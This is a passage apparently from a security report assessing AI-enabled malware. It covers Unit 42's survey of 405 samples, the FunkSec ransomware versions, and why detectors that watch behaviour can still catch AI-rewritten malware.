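Malware that involves AI in some way seems to be much more common in collections than in attacks. *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), by Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined 405 such samples. Only 12 (3 per cent) had appeared on customers' computers outside test environments, and the company's products blocked all 12. The rest were mostly demonstrations by researchers, files that organisations used to test their own security, and ordinary malware with the name of an AI product attached. Some of the demonstration ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay, asked for payment to an address from which nobody could have retrieved the money.

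None of the 12 samples attacked an AI analyst, as far as Unit 42's descriptions show. Seven were versions of FunkSec, a ransomware program that an AI model probably helped write. Another was a fake recipe app, which alone reached more than 50 organisations. The count therefore covers a much broader group of malware than Talos's 84 samples.

Unit 42 says that about 97 per cent of the samples exist only in test environments and public collections, but records from one company's customers can't establish that. It also searched for exact copies, which would miss new versions of the same malware. FunkSec's developer produced seven versions in six days, and a search for those seven would not have found an eighth. The customer records cover only December 2024 to June 2025, ending more than a year before ESET reported GuardBreaker, so they are weak evidence about the situation in late 2026.

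In November 2025 Google reported at least five malware families that used AI to alter themselves and hide from defenders (Geller, 2025, *AI-based malware makes attacks stealthier and more adaptive*). Some new strains changed during an attack. This is a serious problem for a detector that looks for exact copies of known files, because each new version can look different. But a rewritten program that steals passwords still has to collect them and send them somewhere, and a detector that watches behaviour can look for that. A program that consults an outside model during an attack may also leave traces, such as the address of the AI service or the text of the request, and CAIRN searches for both.

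AI may matter more for how quickly attackers work. Unit 42 reports that none of its samples required a new method of detection, but it takes FunkSec's rapid succession of versions as a sign that AI speeds up ransomware development. If attackers can produce malware more quickly, defenders will have more files to examine and more reason to let a language model read them first.
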